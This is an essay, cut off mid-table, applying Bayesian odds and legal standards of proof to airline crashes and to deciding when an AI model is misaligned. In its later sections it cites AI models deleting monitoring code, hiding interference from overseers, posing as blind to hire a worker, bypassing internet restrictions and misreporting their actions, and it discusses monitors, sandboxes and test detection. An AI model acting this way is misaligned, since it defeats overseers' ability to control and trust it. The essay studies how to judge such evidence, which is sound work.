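The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose the airline's investigators find three things, with invented figures:

- The flight recorder shows that somebody held the control column forward for six seconds. They would expect this in 80 per cent of deliberate dives and 20 per cent of accidental knocks, a ratio of 4.
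- The captain had set the cockpit door to refuse the first officer's entry code. They would expect this of 60 per cent of pilots planning to crash and 10 per cent of other pilots, a ratio of 6.
- A week earlier, he had asked his insurer what his policy would pay if he died at work. They would expect this of 30 per cent of pilots planning to crash and 10 per cent of others, a ratio of 3.

The investigators can multiply the ratios if the items are independent within each group. Among pilots who intend to crash, those who block the door must be no more likely than the rest to ring their insurer, and the same must be true among innocent pilots.

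| Evidence considered | Prior of 5% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 (5%) | 1 to 99 (1%) |
| Control column | 4 to 19 (17%) | 4 to 99 (4%) |
| Column and door | 24 to 19 (56%) | 24 to 99 (20%) |
| Column, door and insurer | 72 to 19 (79%) | 72 to 99 (42%) |

A probability of 79 per cent meets the preponderance standard. It also narrowly meets the clear and convincing standard if that means 75 per cent, the average answer in a survey of 170 federal judges that Vars cites. It falls short of the 91 per cent required for a criminal conviction if convicting an innocent person is treated as ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If the safety manager had started at 1 per cent, the same evidence would not meet even the preponderance standard.

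Kaplow rearranges the theorem to show how strong the evidence must be. The combined likelihood ratio must exceed the prior odds against the claim multiplied by the odds the standard requires.

| Standard | Odds required | Ratio needed from 5% | Ratio needed from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | 1 to 1 | 19 | 99 |
| Clear and convincing, at 75% | 3 to 1 | 57 | 297 |
| Reasonable doubt, at 90% | 9 to 1 | 171 | 891 |

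The evidence against the captain has a combined likelihood ratio of 72. Lowering the prior from 5 to 1 per cent means that meeting any standard takes evidence about five times as strong, while moving from preponderance to clear and convincing evidence takes evidence only three times as strong. Two jurors who agree about the standard and the evidence can still reach different verdicts if they start with different estimates of how often captains try to crash.

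The right prior isn't obvious. Kaplow describes it as the base rate in the relevant population, but the captain belongs to many populations. Very few airline captains ever try to crash, though the proportion must be higher among captains whose aircraft fell 2,000 feet while they were alone at the controls. If the 5 per cent already reflects the fall, the investigators cannot use the fall again as evidence.

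A single item is also easy to misjudge if you look only at how often it appears in harmful cases and not at how often it appears in harmless ones. Most suicidal pilots probably never ring their insurer, but the call can still be strong evidence. In one of Kaplow's examples, an item appears in only 1 in 100 harmful cases but in just 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, so its ratio is 10. Another appears in 1 in 5 harmful cases and 4 in 5 harmless ones, so its ratio is a quarter and finding it makes harm less likely.

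A search that finds nothing can also have a ratio below one. Suppose doctors find no sign of depression in the captain, and they would expect that result for 40 per cent of pilots planning to crash and 90 per cent of others. The odds that he meant to crash fall from 72:19 to 32:19, or 63 per cent. The Singapore police found no motive for the SilkAir captain, which should also have lowered the odds of a deliberate dive, though probably not by a large factor.

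### Evidence that shares a cause

Multiplying the ratios is wrong if two items of evidence have a common cause. For example, if the airline had warned its crews of a hijacking threat that week, a frightened captain might block the cockpit door and check his life insurance.

If the blocked door and the call to the insurer are treated separately, their combined ratio is 6 × 3 = 18. This assumes that only 1 per cent of innocent captains (10 per cent of 10 per cent) would do both. If the threat raises that figure to 5 per cent, and the figure for guilty captains stays at 18 per cent, the combined ratio is only 3.6. With the control column included, the odds are then 14.4 to 19 and the probability falls from 79 to 43 per cent, so the airline's three facts no longer meet the preponderance standard.

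Shared causes are easy to miss when evidence comes from different people. If three flight attendants report that the captain seemed desperate, but all three heard it from the first officer, their reports count as only one piece of evidence.

### The conjunction problem

A claimant suing for fraud has to prove several things, including that the defendant made a false statement, that he knew it was false, and that the claimant relied on it. Suppose each of these three is 70 per cent likely and they are independent. Each is more likely than not, but the probability that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. A court that checks them one at a time will find for the claimant even though at least one of them is probably false.

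Courts generally check each element of a claim separately. They tell jurors that the claimant must prove every element to the required standard, and do not tell them to multiply the elements' probabilities together. One reason not to multiply is that dividing a claim into more elements would make it harder to prove. With three independent elements, each would have to be about 79 per cent likely for the whole claim to pass 50 per cent, and with four, about 84 per cent.

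One response is that the elements of a real case are seldom independent. Somebody who made a false statement about his own bank balance, for example, probably knew it was false. If all we know is that three elements are each 70 per cent likely, the probability of all three could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen argued, more radically, that proof in court doesn't follow the usual rules of probability and that a case is only as well proved as its weakest element. Other theorists keep those rules and apply the standard of proof to the whole claim.

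When the threshold is based on the consequences of error, it makes most sense to apply the standard to the whole claim. A company that withdraws an AI model for deliberately deleting monitoring code has made a mistake if any necessary part of that allegation is false. If the act, knowledge, purpose and disposition were each 70 per cent likely and independent, the full allegation would be only 24 per cent likely.

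Investigators can avoid assuming that the parts are independent by estimating the probability of each one given that the earlier ones are true. They might be 95 per cent sure that the model deleted the code, 80 per cent sure that, if it did, it knew this was unwanted, and 70 per cent sure that, if it knew, it had a goal of its own. The probability of all three is then about 53 per cent.

### Whether a grave allegation needs stronger evidence

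Lawyers often say that a serious accusation needs strong proof. They may mean that the court should apply a higher standard of proof, or that serious wrongdoing is rare and so has a lower prior probability.

Lord Hoffmann, a British judge, illustrated the lower prior with an animal seen in a London park. Showing that it is a lioness takes better evidence than showing that it is an Alsatian because lionesses are much rarer in parks, even though the standard of proof is the same for both. *Lioness or Alsatian?* (2008) reports that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, used this example to explain that the balance of probabilities does not vary with the gravity of the issue.

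Raising the standard of proof can have the same effect as lowering the prior. For a claim with a prior of 5 per cent, moving from preponderance to clear and convincing evidence raises the likelihood ratio needed from 19 to 57. Keeping preponderance and lowering the prior to about 1.7 per cent does the same. The two approaches give different results when a serious accusation is not improbable. If somebody deliberately injured a baby and only two people could have done it, the accusation against each is very serious, but its prior is about 50 per cent. A court that adjusts only for improbability needs just slight evidence to choose between them, while a court that raises the standard needs more.

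#### Briginshaw

In *Briginshaw v. Briginshaw* (1938), a husband seeking a divorce appealed to the High Court of Australia. He alleged that his estranged wife had committed adultery with a bank clerk after a dance. His main evidence was confessions that the pair had supposedly made to a private inquiry agent and a volunteer helper, but the wife and the clerk both denied the adultery on oath. "I do not know what to believe," the trial judge said. He thought the husband's account might well be the more probable one, but he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt, so he dismissed the petition.

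According to Chamberlains' *You Better Back That Up! The Briginshaw Principle*, the High Court found that the judge had used the wrong standard but dismissed the appeal because the husband would have lost under the civil standard too. In a passage that Australian lawyers still cite, Justice Dixon recognised only two standards and rejected any intermediate one for fraud or similar charges. But he held that whether a court is reasonably satisfied must depend on how serious the allegation is, how unlikely such an event is, and how grave the consequences are. He also required "an actual persuasion" that the event happened, and held that a mechanical comparison of probabilities could not provide it.

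The unlikelihood of the event belongs in the prior, but the gravity of the consequences affects how much harm an error would do, so the decision theory behind thresholds puts it in the standard. Dixon combined the two while denying that the standard had changed. One of his examples is that evidence good enough to decide on which of two dates something happened may not be good enough to prove serious wrongdoing. This fits either reading, because neither date is especially unlikely and little depends on the answer.

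A later decision of the High Court of Australia suggests that an allegation's gravity matters apart from its probability. A civil jury had found that a man unlawfully killed a woman whose will benefited him, although a criminal jury had acquitted him. The judges thought the circumstantial evidence sufficient and held that the acquittal did not settle the civil question. They still found a mistrial, because the trial judge's directions would have led jurors to disregard the gravity of the issue. New South Wales has since put the relevant factors into section 140(2) of its Evidence Act 1995, which the law firm McCabes describes as effectively subsuming the *Briginshaw* principle.

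#### Re H and Re B

In the English case *Re H* (1996), the local authority went ahead with proceedings to take children into care although a jury had acquitted a stepfather of sexual abuse. Lord Nicholls reasoned that a more serious allegation is generally less likely to be true and so needs stronger evidence. This is an argument about prior probabilities, and the case digest *Evidence allowed* quotes him defining the standard itself as "more likely than not".

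Many people misunderstood him. *The standard of proof in children cases* (Maclean and Hall, 2008) says that after *Re H* it was generally accepted that serious allegations about children had to meet an enhanced standard.

The House of Lords rejected that reading in *In re B (Children)* (2008), after a judge could not decide whether alleged sexual abuse had taken place. Lord Hoffmann said that there is only one civil standard. Baroness Hale added that neither the seriousness of the allegation nor the seriousness of the consequences should change it, and that there is "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". A court may start by assuming that most parents do not abuse their children, but evidence about a particular family can quickly outweigh that assumption.

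Lord Hoffmann also explained how the confusion arose, in a passage that the website Stop Injustice Now (2008) reproduces. In some earlier cases, judges had wanted something like the criminal standard because a civil order would have serious consequences. In others, they had merely observed that improbable events need strong evidence. In the rest, they had confused the two ideas.

English courts have therefore settled on lowering the prior, and only where the facts support it. The Australian cases are harder to interpret consistently, because Dixon let the consequences count as well. That was reasonable, since the harm of a mistaken finding does bear on how sure a court should be. The advantage of the English rule is that judges don't have to weigh that harm afresh in each case. But a court that raises the standard because an accusation is terrible should not also lower the prior for that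 reason alone. In the captain's case, doing both would raise the ratio needed from 19 to 297.

In *Re B*, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system in which a fact either happened or did not. A judge who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a parent abused a child must therefore treat the abuse as not having happened, and cannot use it to predict future harm. An airline, by contrast, can ground a pilot over a 5 per cent chance.

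Baroness Hale defended the rule by arguing that accused parents would have to prove their innocence if a real possibility of abuse were enough. The UK Supreme Court again rejected the "real possibility" test in *Re S-B (Children)* in 2009. The rule protects families from intervention based on suspicion alone, but it also leaves some children without protection they might receive if courts weighed only the harm from each kind of error.

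### The less unlikely of two stories

In August 1978 the *Popi M*, a cargo ship in poor repair, sank in calm water off Algeria after a large hole opened in the side of its engine room. The owners claimed on their insurance. The House of Lords' *Rhesa Shipping Company S.A. v Edmunds (Popi M)* (1985) explains that they had to prove a "peril of the sea" had sunk the ship. They suggested a collision with a submerged submarine, while the insurers blamed wear and tear.

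The trial judge effectively ruled out the insurers' explanation of how the hull had worn through. He found the submarine theory unbelievable, but accepted it because he thought the alternatives were even less plausible. The Law Lords reversed his decision.

Lord Brandon compared the judge's reasoning to Sherlock Holmes's advice that, once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. He objected that a judge can always hold that the party with the burden of proof has not met it. Elimination also requires knowledge of all the relevant facts, and the ship lay too deep for a diver to examine the hole. Finally, he thought it contrary to common sense to find that an extremely improbable event had probably happened.

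The appeal to common sense goes too far if "improbable" means improbable before the sinking. Suppose submarines cause one such sinking in every million voyages and all other causes together account for one in ten million. If a ship sinks in this way, the odds are ten to one that a submarine was responsible. Lord Brandon's point about missing facts is much stronger. An old hull can fail in ways that no expert at the trial described, and those possibilities make a submarine less likely to be the cause.

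In the Court of Appeal case *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the less unlikely of two explanations for a fire prevailed. An electrician, Michael Nulty, was working alone in a recycling centre shortly before the fire broke out there. The trial judge ruled out an intruder, which left two possibilities. Either Nulty had dropped a cigarette end, or a disused cable that was still live had started the fire. The judge thought neither was inherently likely, but he considered the cable only a remote possibility, so he held that the cigarette became the probable cause "in law".

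The appeal judges denied that any such rule exists. A court that has ruled out the alternatives must still ask whether the remaining explanation is more likely than not. The judges upheld the finding anyway because, although both explanations were unlikely, the cigarette theory required only that a careful man had been careless once. The main version of the cable theory required a rat to gnaw through tough insulation, somebody to move the damaged part against metal during a power cut, the returning current to start a smouldering fire, and the cable to stay live for more than half an hour.

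To use invented figures, if each of the four steps in the cable theory had a 20 per cent chance given the ones before it, the theory would have a prior probability of 0.16 per cent. A 1 per cent chance that Nulty would smoke there and start a fire would be about six times as large. If every other cause were excluded, the cigarette would be about 86 per cent likely to have caused the fire.

The court would not have approved of this calculation. It said one cannot properly speak of a 25 per cent chance that something has happened, because it either has or has not. But a probability can describe what a person knows about the past, as when a doctor says there is a 25 per cent chance that a patient has already had a small stroke. Kaye calls such probabilities "personal" for this reason. The court's warning about "pseudo-mathematics" is more persuasive, since nobody at the trial could have measured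 the chance of a rat gnawing that cable.

Lord Justice Toulson also rejected one piece of evidence, a note in which Nulty blamed the cable. The trial judge had counted the note against him, but Toulson considered the suggestion "equally consistent with guilt or innocence", which amounts to a likelihood ratio of one.

### Comparing explanations instead of computing probabilities

The American legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think jurors do not, and should not, decide cases by calculating probabilities. In their view, often called relative plausibility, jurors compare the two sides' explanations and ask which best accounts for the evidence. Vars quotes their claim that probabilistic theories are "parasitic" on such comparisons.

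The captain's case illustrates their point. The investigators could estimate that 60 per cent of pilots planning to crash would block the door only because they had a story about why such a pilot would want to keep his colleague out. The likelihood ratio expresses that judgment as a number but does not remove the need for it.

Comparing explanations also eases the conjunction problem. A defendant's account usually has several parts too, and jurors who compare two complete stories don't have to ask whether either is more than 50 per cent likely. Standards higher than preponderance then require one story to be better by a wider margin. Vars cites a formulation by Pardo in which a fact is proved by clear and convincing evidence if the explanation that includes it is "clearly and convincingly better" than those that do not.

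The *Popi M* is a difficulty for this view because the better of two explanations may still be improbable. SilkAir is another, because the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the families had to show more than that their explanation was better than each of the airline's. Allen and Pardo can reply that jurors may consider explanations that neither side proposed, including a combination of several ways the defendant might be innocent. That answers the objection, but jurors who must weigh one explanation against all the others combined are doing something very close to asking whether that explanation is more likely than not to be true.

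Vars keeps the probabilistic approach partly because appellate courts use it and it is easier to quantify. An investigator can use explanations to decide what evidence to look for, and rough odds to catch mistakes that a good story hides, such as ignoring a very low prior or counting one witness three times.

### The gatecrasher paradox

Jonathan Cohen also devised the rodeo case, in which the organiser can prove only that 501 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay. Kaye discusses a similar case by Tribe, in which a bus runs a woman down and her only evidence against the Blue Bus Company is that it operates 80 per cent of the buses in town. The probability far exceeds what the standard requires, yet critics of the probabilistic view assume that she would lose.

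Kaye's appeal to missing evidence works well against the organiser, who could have issued numbered tickets. But many people would still be reluctant to find for a claimant who could not have obtained better evidence.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the particular defendant. A witness who saw a blue bus was affected by the bus that was there, whereas the company's market share was 80 per cent whichever bus hit the woman. But courts rely heavily on evidence whose value is statistical, including DNA matches, and relying on a witness who is right 70 per cent of the time will lead to more errors than relying on an 80 per cent market share.

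David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher focus on what would have happened if the claim were false. If the spectator had paid, a reliable witness probably would not have said he climbed the fence, but the headcount would have been almost the same. They connect this to incentives, because a person who knows the headcount will make him liable whether or not he pays has no reason to buy a ticket. A critic can answer that a court's job in a single case is to get the facts right, and that refusing to use accurate evidence will produce more errors. If the organiser sued all 1,000 spectators, finding for him every time would produce 499 errors, compared with 501 if the court always found against him.

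In Kaplow's terms, the headcount has a likelihood ratio of about one, because it is practically as likely whether this spectator paid or not, and the 50.1 per cent is entirely a prior. Kaplow argues that prior probabilities have no central role in the best rule when the law aims to influence behaviour. On that view the organiser should lose, because his evidence does not distinguish people who paid from people who did not.

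Courts do sometimes rely on a high prior. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a claimant can win by showing that an accident was of a kind that usually results from carelessness. Kaplow treats this as a case where the claim starts out probable and the defendant loses unless he produces evidence that lowers the odds enough. Courts therefore seem most resistant to base rates that describe a crowd and give little information about the event.

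### Repeating an AI system's run

Investigators can rerun an AI model under changed conditions to measure likelihood ratios that an accident investigator would have to guess. In the SilkAir case, simulator tests could repeat the aircraft's movements but not the captain's thinking, and nobody could put him back in the same situation to see whether he would dive again.

Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it, and investigators think it either wanted to escape monitoring or was trying to make a slow program faster. They rerun it with a program that is already fast. If the speed explanation is right, deletions should become much rarer. If deletions are as common as before, the escape explanation becomes more likely, provided that the model noticed the change in speed. A crash investigator can make the same kind of prediction about a pilot but cannot test it.

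Rerunning a model many times reduces the effect of chance, but it does not remove a flaw that affects every run. If the model detects that the reconstruction is a test, investigators who treated a thousand reruns as independent pieces of evidence would become extremely confident without good reason.

Even a perfect reconstruction shows what the model tends to do, not what it did on one occasion. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point can diverge, and the same harmful act can have different reasons. In the simulated AI laboratory of Lynch and colleagues, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Someone who knew only that it had interfered in another run could estimate the chance that it hid the interference at about 58 per cent.

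That figure meets the preponderance standard in the same way as the headcount at the rodeo. It is a better base rate, because it comes from the same model in the same situation, but it would be 58 per cent whether or not Gemini had concealed anything in the further run. To find out whether it had, investigators would need the records of that run, such as the commands Gemini issued, the reasoning it wrote and the report it gave the team. The reruns would help them interpret those records, for instance by showing how often an honest run produces a similarly incomplete report.

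For a company deciding whether to keep using the model, the tendency to conceal may matter more than the original act. A 58 per cent rate of concealment is alarming even if the model concealed nothing in the run that prompted the investigation.

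## Choosing a standard for the claim that an AI system is misaligned

People who build and study AI systems disagree about how much evidence of misalignment is enough. Some want strong evidence before anyone makes the claim, some would act on suspicion, and others would make the developer prove the system is safe. Another option is to require different amounts of evidence for different decisions, as the airline and the criminal court did with the captain.

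### Strong evidence before anyone makes the claim

In the 1970s, several psychologists believed they were teaching apes to use human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right ones. One 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

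Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) is repeating these mistakes. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, accept that AI systems might scheme and that the danger deserves serious study. They object that many studies rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't define what would count as scheming, and describe models as if they had human beliefs and wishes.

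In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 posed as a blind person while trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and, because GPT-4 could not browse, used the website on its behalf. A study of cheating at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of hacking, although a model that makes one may just be playing badly. Summerfield and colleagues compare the experiments on shutdown resistance to asking a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model wavered, the result would be formally the same, but nobody would find it frightening.

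They worry that weak claims will influence policy and that work without credibility will damage the whole field. The second worry proved reasonable. Their critique had called for better research because the risks might be real. But according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, used it to dismiss the research altogether, arguing that such tests rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines".

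Some of the researchers under criticism defended their methods. Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's study of blackmail, told Transformer that he had deliberately built a shocking demonstration to teach people what the risks look like. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the study, agreed that machine learning researchers need more training in experimental design, but thought the field would also keep needing faster, less rigorous work because models change so quickly. Summerfield and colleagues concede that running every possible control could delay a study until it no longer matters much.

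They also consider the objection that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should use a "liberal decision criterion" and accept any kind of data as evidence of it. They reply that letting the stakes affect how you assess the evidence leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. They are right that the stakes shouldn't change the estimated probability, but the stakes should still affect the threshold for acting, which is why the airline could ground its captain at a probability of 5 per cent. Their case for requiring strong evidence is therefore persuasive about what researchers should assert, but much less so about what precautions a company should take.

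### Acting when nobody can rule the danger out

Developers already act on weak evidence of some dangers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The framework describes treating models as over a capability threshold when the company was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached", even without direct evidence that it had been.

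OpenAI applied this approach to Astra, a model it was preparing for release in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the company's statement that "we cannot rule out the critical capability level at this time". A model at that level could find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI had not concluded that Astra could do this, but it paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

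Most of the dangers that OpenAI handles this way are capabilities a model might have. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and undermining safeguards are closer to misalignment, but the framework puts them in a separate group of research categories that do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking.

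The 2026 framework adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, and names misalignment as one possible source of the latter. But its tiers for loss of control still describe capabilities. A model reaches the second tier if it has roughly an expert's impact on complex work and can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its chain of thought. A misaligned model that lacks these abilities would not qualify, even though an obedient model that has them could. OpenAI says these tiers "remain exploratory", except for the risks of self-improvement.

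The "cannot rule out" standard would be hard to extend to misalignment. If skilled testers try for weeks to make a model write a working cyberattack and it never comes close, they have fairly good evidence that it can't. Weeks of good behavior are weaker evidence that a model is aligned, because it may have detected that it is being tested. No developer can currently rule out misalignment in a highly capable model, so a rule that required a pause whenever misalignment couldn't be ruled out would apply to every such model and wouldn't help the developer tell which ones to worry about.

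One solution is to require a specific warning sign, much as American police need grounds for suspecting the particular person they arrest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this kind. Automated monitors watch the company's more capable models during training and testing with tools. If a monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive".

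This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and "conclusively" is a demanding standard. The rule is reasonable because an unnecessary pause of a few hours does little harm and is easy to reverse, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether to abandon a model.

### Making the developer prove safety

The SilkAir families lost in Singapore because they had the burden of proof and nobody knew why the aircraft had dived. Critics of an AI company would often be in the same position if they had to prove that a model was misaligned before the company stopped using it. If the company instead had to prove that the model was safe, it could not use the model while the same uncertainty remained.

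Developers would meet this burden with a safety case for deploying the model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan trace the practice to safety-critical industries in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moves the requirement earlier, to training. It proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and can accidentally reward it for cheating. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

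The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes what the documentation would cover. Developers would check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits beyond which training could not proceed. They would attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, to find gaps. They would also store transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

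Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, as a single juror can prevent a conviction where the law requires unanimity. They would include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. But all of these managers work for the company that wants to train the model, and a court would not let a party with the burden of proof choose its own employees as the jury.

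#### How large a test would have to be

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a developer can conclude about a model's safety when the model answers many test prompts without producing anything harmful.

Suppose a model would be too dangerous to release if it gave harmful answers at rate p, and acceptable at half that rate. If the prompts are independent, the probability of no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ for the dangerous model and (1 − p/2)ⁿ for the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is therefore ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ. The further this ratio falls below one, the stronger the evidence of safety.

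AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a result with no harmful answers has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence of safety, but if the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. A model that gives harmful answers at the lower rate would still produce none on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time.

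Kaur calculates the highest acceptable ratio by comparing how harmful the two errors are. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 100 or lower. If the odds are even before the test, the test must produce a ratio of 0.01 or lower.

| Dangerous rate of harmful answers | Clean answers needed |
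|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 914 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,203 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,096 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examines has 2,100 prompts, so existing suites can be large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. The number of clean answers needed also depends on the prior, and a developer with good reason to start from odds of 1 to 9 would need only 478 for the first row.

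Rare harms matter because companies use models heavily. If a model sabotaged 1 task in 10,000 and customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would sabotage about 100 daily. But a test of 2,100 tasks would probably include no sabotage.

More prompts would not solve every problem. Kaur notes that many prompts are variations on a few templates, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts would. A test that finds no harmful answers also does not show that harm is rare in ordinary use unless the test resembles that use. Kaur's method counts harmful answers whatever their cause, so it cannot distinguish a misaligned model from a confused one.

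A skilled attack can be much more informative than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team's method for provoking harm succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails once against a new model, that failure is about as strong evidence that the model is acceptable as 4,400 clean answers when the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000. But the team has to try the method on a model known to have the flaw to learn that it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the new model is better at recognising tests than the known one, the failure is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

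#### Proving safety without proving alignment

A developer that can't show a model is aligned may still be able to show that the model could do little harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes this approach. The company says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and trains its frontier models without live internet access. Models get more access as they move into use, and their alignment then matters more. Each model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

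A developer with a good sandbox can train a model even if it thinks the model may well be misaligned. This is sensible while the sandbox holds, but a safety case based on the sandbox doesn't show what the model would do outside it. The developer still needs evidence of alignment before giving the model access to customers' computers.

Moving the burden of proof also achieves little until somebody sets the standard of proof. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. "Sufficient" could mean anything from more likely than not to work to nearly certain to work. Developers would measure progress partly by perplexity, or how well a model predicts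 the next piece of text. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that the proposal leaves enforcement open.

### What each error costs

A false positive deprives people of a useful system and wastes money on protection they did not need. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer. In September it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them bypassed its internet restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. These halts indicate what a false positive might involve, though neither was necessarily one.

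Loss of credibility is harder to quantify. If a company announces that its model is misaligned and later finds that the model had misread a prompt, regulators and customers may ignore the next warning, so a false positive raises the chance of a later false negative.

After a false negative, the company keeps using a model that will do more harm, some of it possibly irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes much smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

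All copies of a model share its flaws, but this justifies a lower threshold of proof only if harm grows faster than usefulness as the number of copies increases. That could happen, for example, if the copies fail simultaneously and overwhelm the people who would repair the damage, or if they help each other evade controls. Otherwise the threshold stays the same, because although a thousand copies may do a thousand times as much harm, withdrawing them also loses a thousand times as much useful work.

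Irreversibility is a better reason. A company can restore a model it wrongly suspended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how access can be restored. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. The harm from a mistaken suspension stops growing once the company ends it, but it cannot restore a customer's destroyed data or bring back someone who has died.

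### A threshold for each decision

Before anyone knows why the model deleted its monitoring code, the company could take any of six steps, from opening an investigation to announcing publicly that the model is misaligned. The costs below are invented and are in millions of dollars. The cost of failing to act is the harm the step would have prevented if the model is misaligned.

| Decision | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of failing to act | Threshold | Nearest legal standard |
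|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 0.2 | 20 | 1% | Indication of a crime, as for giving the FBI a crash inquiry |
| Report to a regulator | 1 | 19 | 5% | Reasonable suspicion |
| Restrict the model's tools | 5 | 45 | 10% | Reasonable suspicion |
| Pause training | 60 | 140 | 30% | Probable cause (criminal procedure) |
| Withdraw the model | 300 | 300 | 50% | Preponderance |
| Declare it misaligned in public | 90 | 30 | 75% | Clear and convincing evidence |

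American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly without arresting him. It is weaker than probable cause, and neither standard has a fixed percentage, so the matches in the upper rows are approximate. No row requires anything close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, because none of these decisions punishes anybody.

Declaring the model misaligned requires strong evidence, even though it does less harm than withdrawing the model. If the company has already withdrawn it, the only harm in staying silent is that others aren't warned. A false declaration could mislead lawmakers and make people sceptical of the next one, as Summerfield and colleagues fear.

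A public declaration also has to persuade people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from inside a model will rarely lead to strong action unless it is backed by behaviour that many people can understand. A company might be 80 per cent sure that a model is misaligned because a detector responds to the model's internal activity, and still convince almost nobody. The essay adds that staff who believe such evidence can adjust their own precautions, and that it could trigger commitments the company made in advance.

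The cost of withdrawal depends on what customers can use instead. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest in tests than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking for permission. Customers lost little because they could keep using the predecessor, which was less than a month old. If a similar alternative cut the cost of wrongful withdrawal in the table from $300 million to $30 million, the threshold would fall from 50 to 9 per cent. OpenAI could also cancel the release without establishing why the model behaved as it did.

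Competition has a similar effect on pausing training. Suppose $40 million of the $60 million cost comes from falling behind rivals. If every developer had to pause on the same evidence, that $40 million would disappear and the threshold would fall from 30 to about 13 per cent. A News reports that OpenAI cites the competitive cost of its September pause in support of common standards. The argument is sound, even though OpenAI benefits if its rivals have to slow down too.

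#### When people dispute the costs

Someone who expects catastrophe may think that failing to act is ten times as bad as the table assumes, while someone who thinks that companies exaggerate the danger may think that acting wrongly is five times as bad. The thresholds change as follows.

| Decision | Original costs | Failing to act is ten times worse | Acting wrongly is five times worse |
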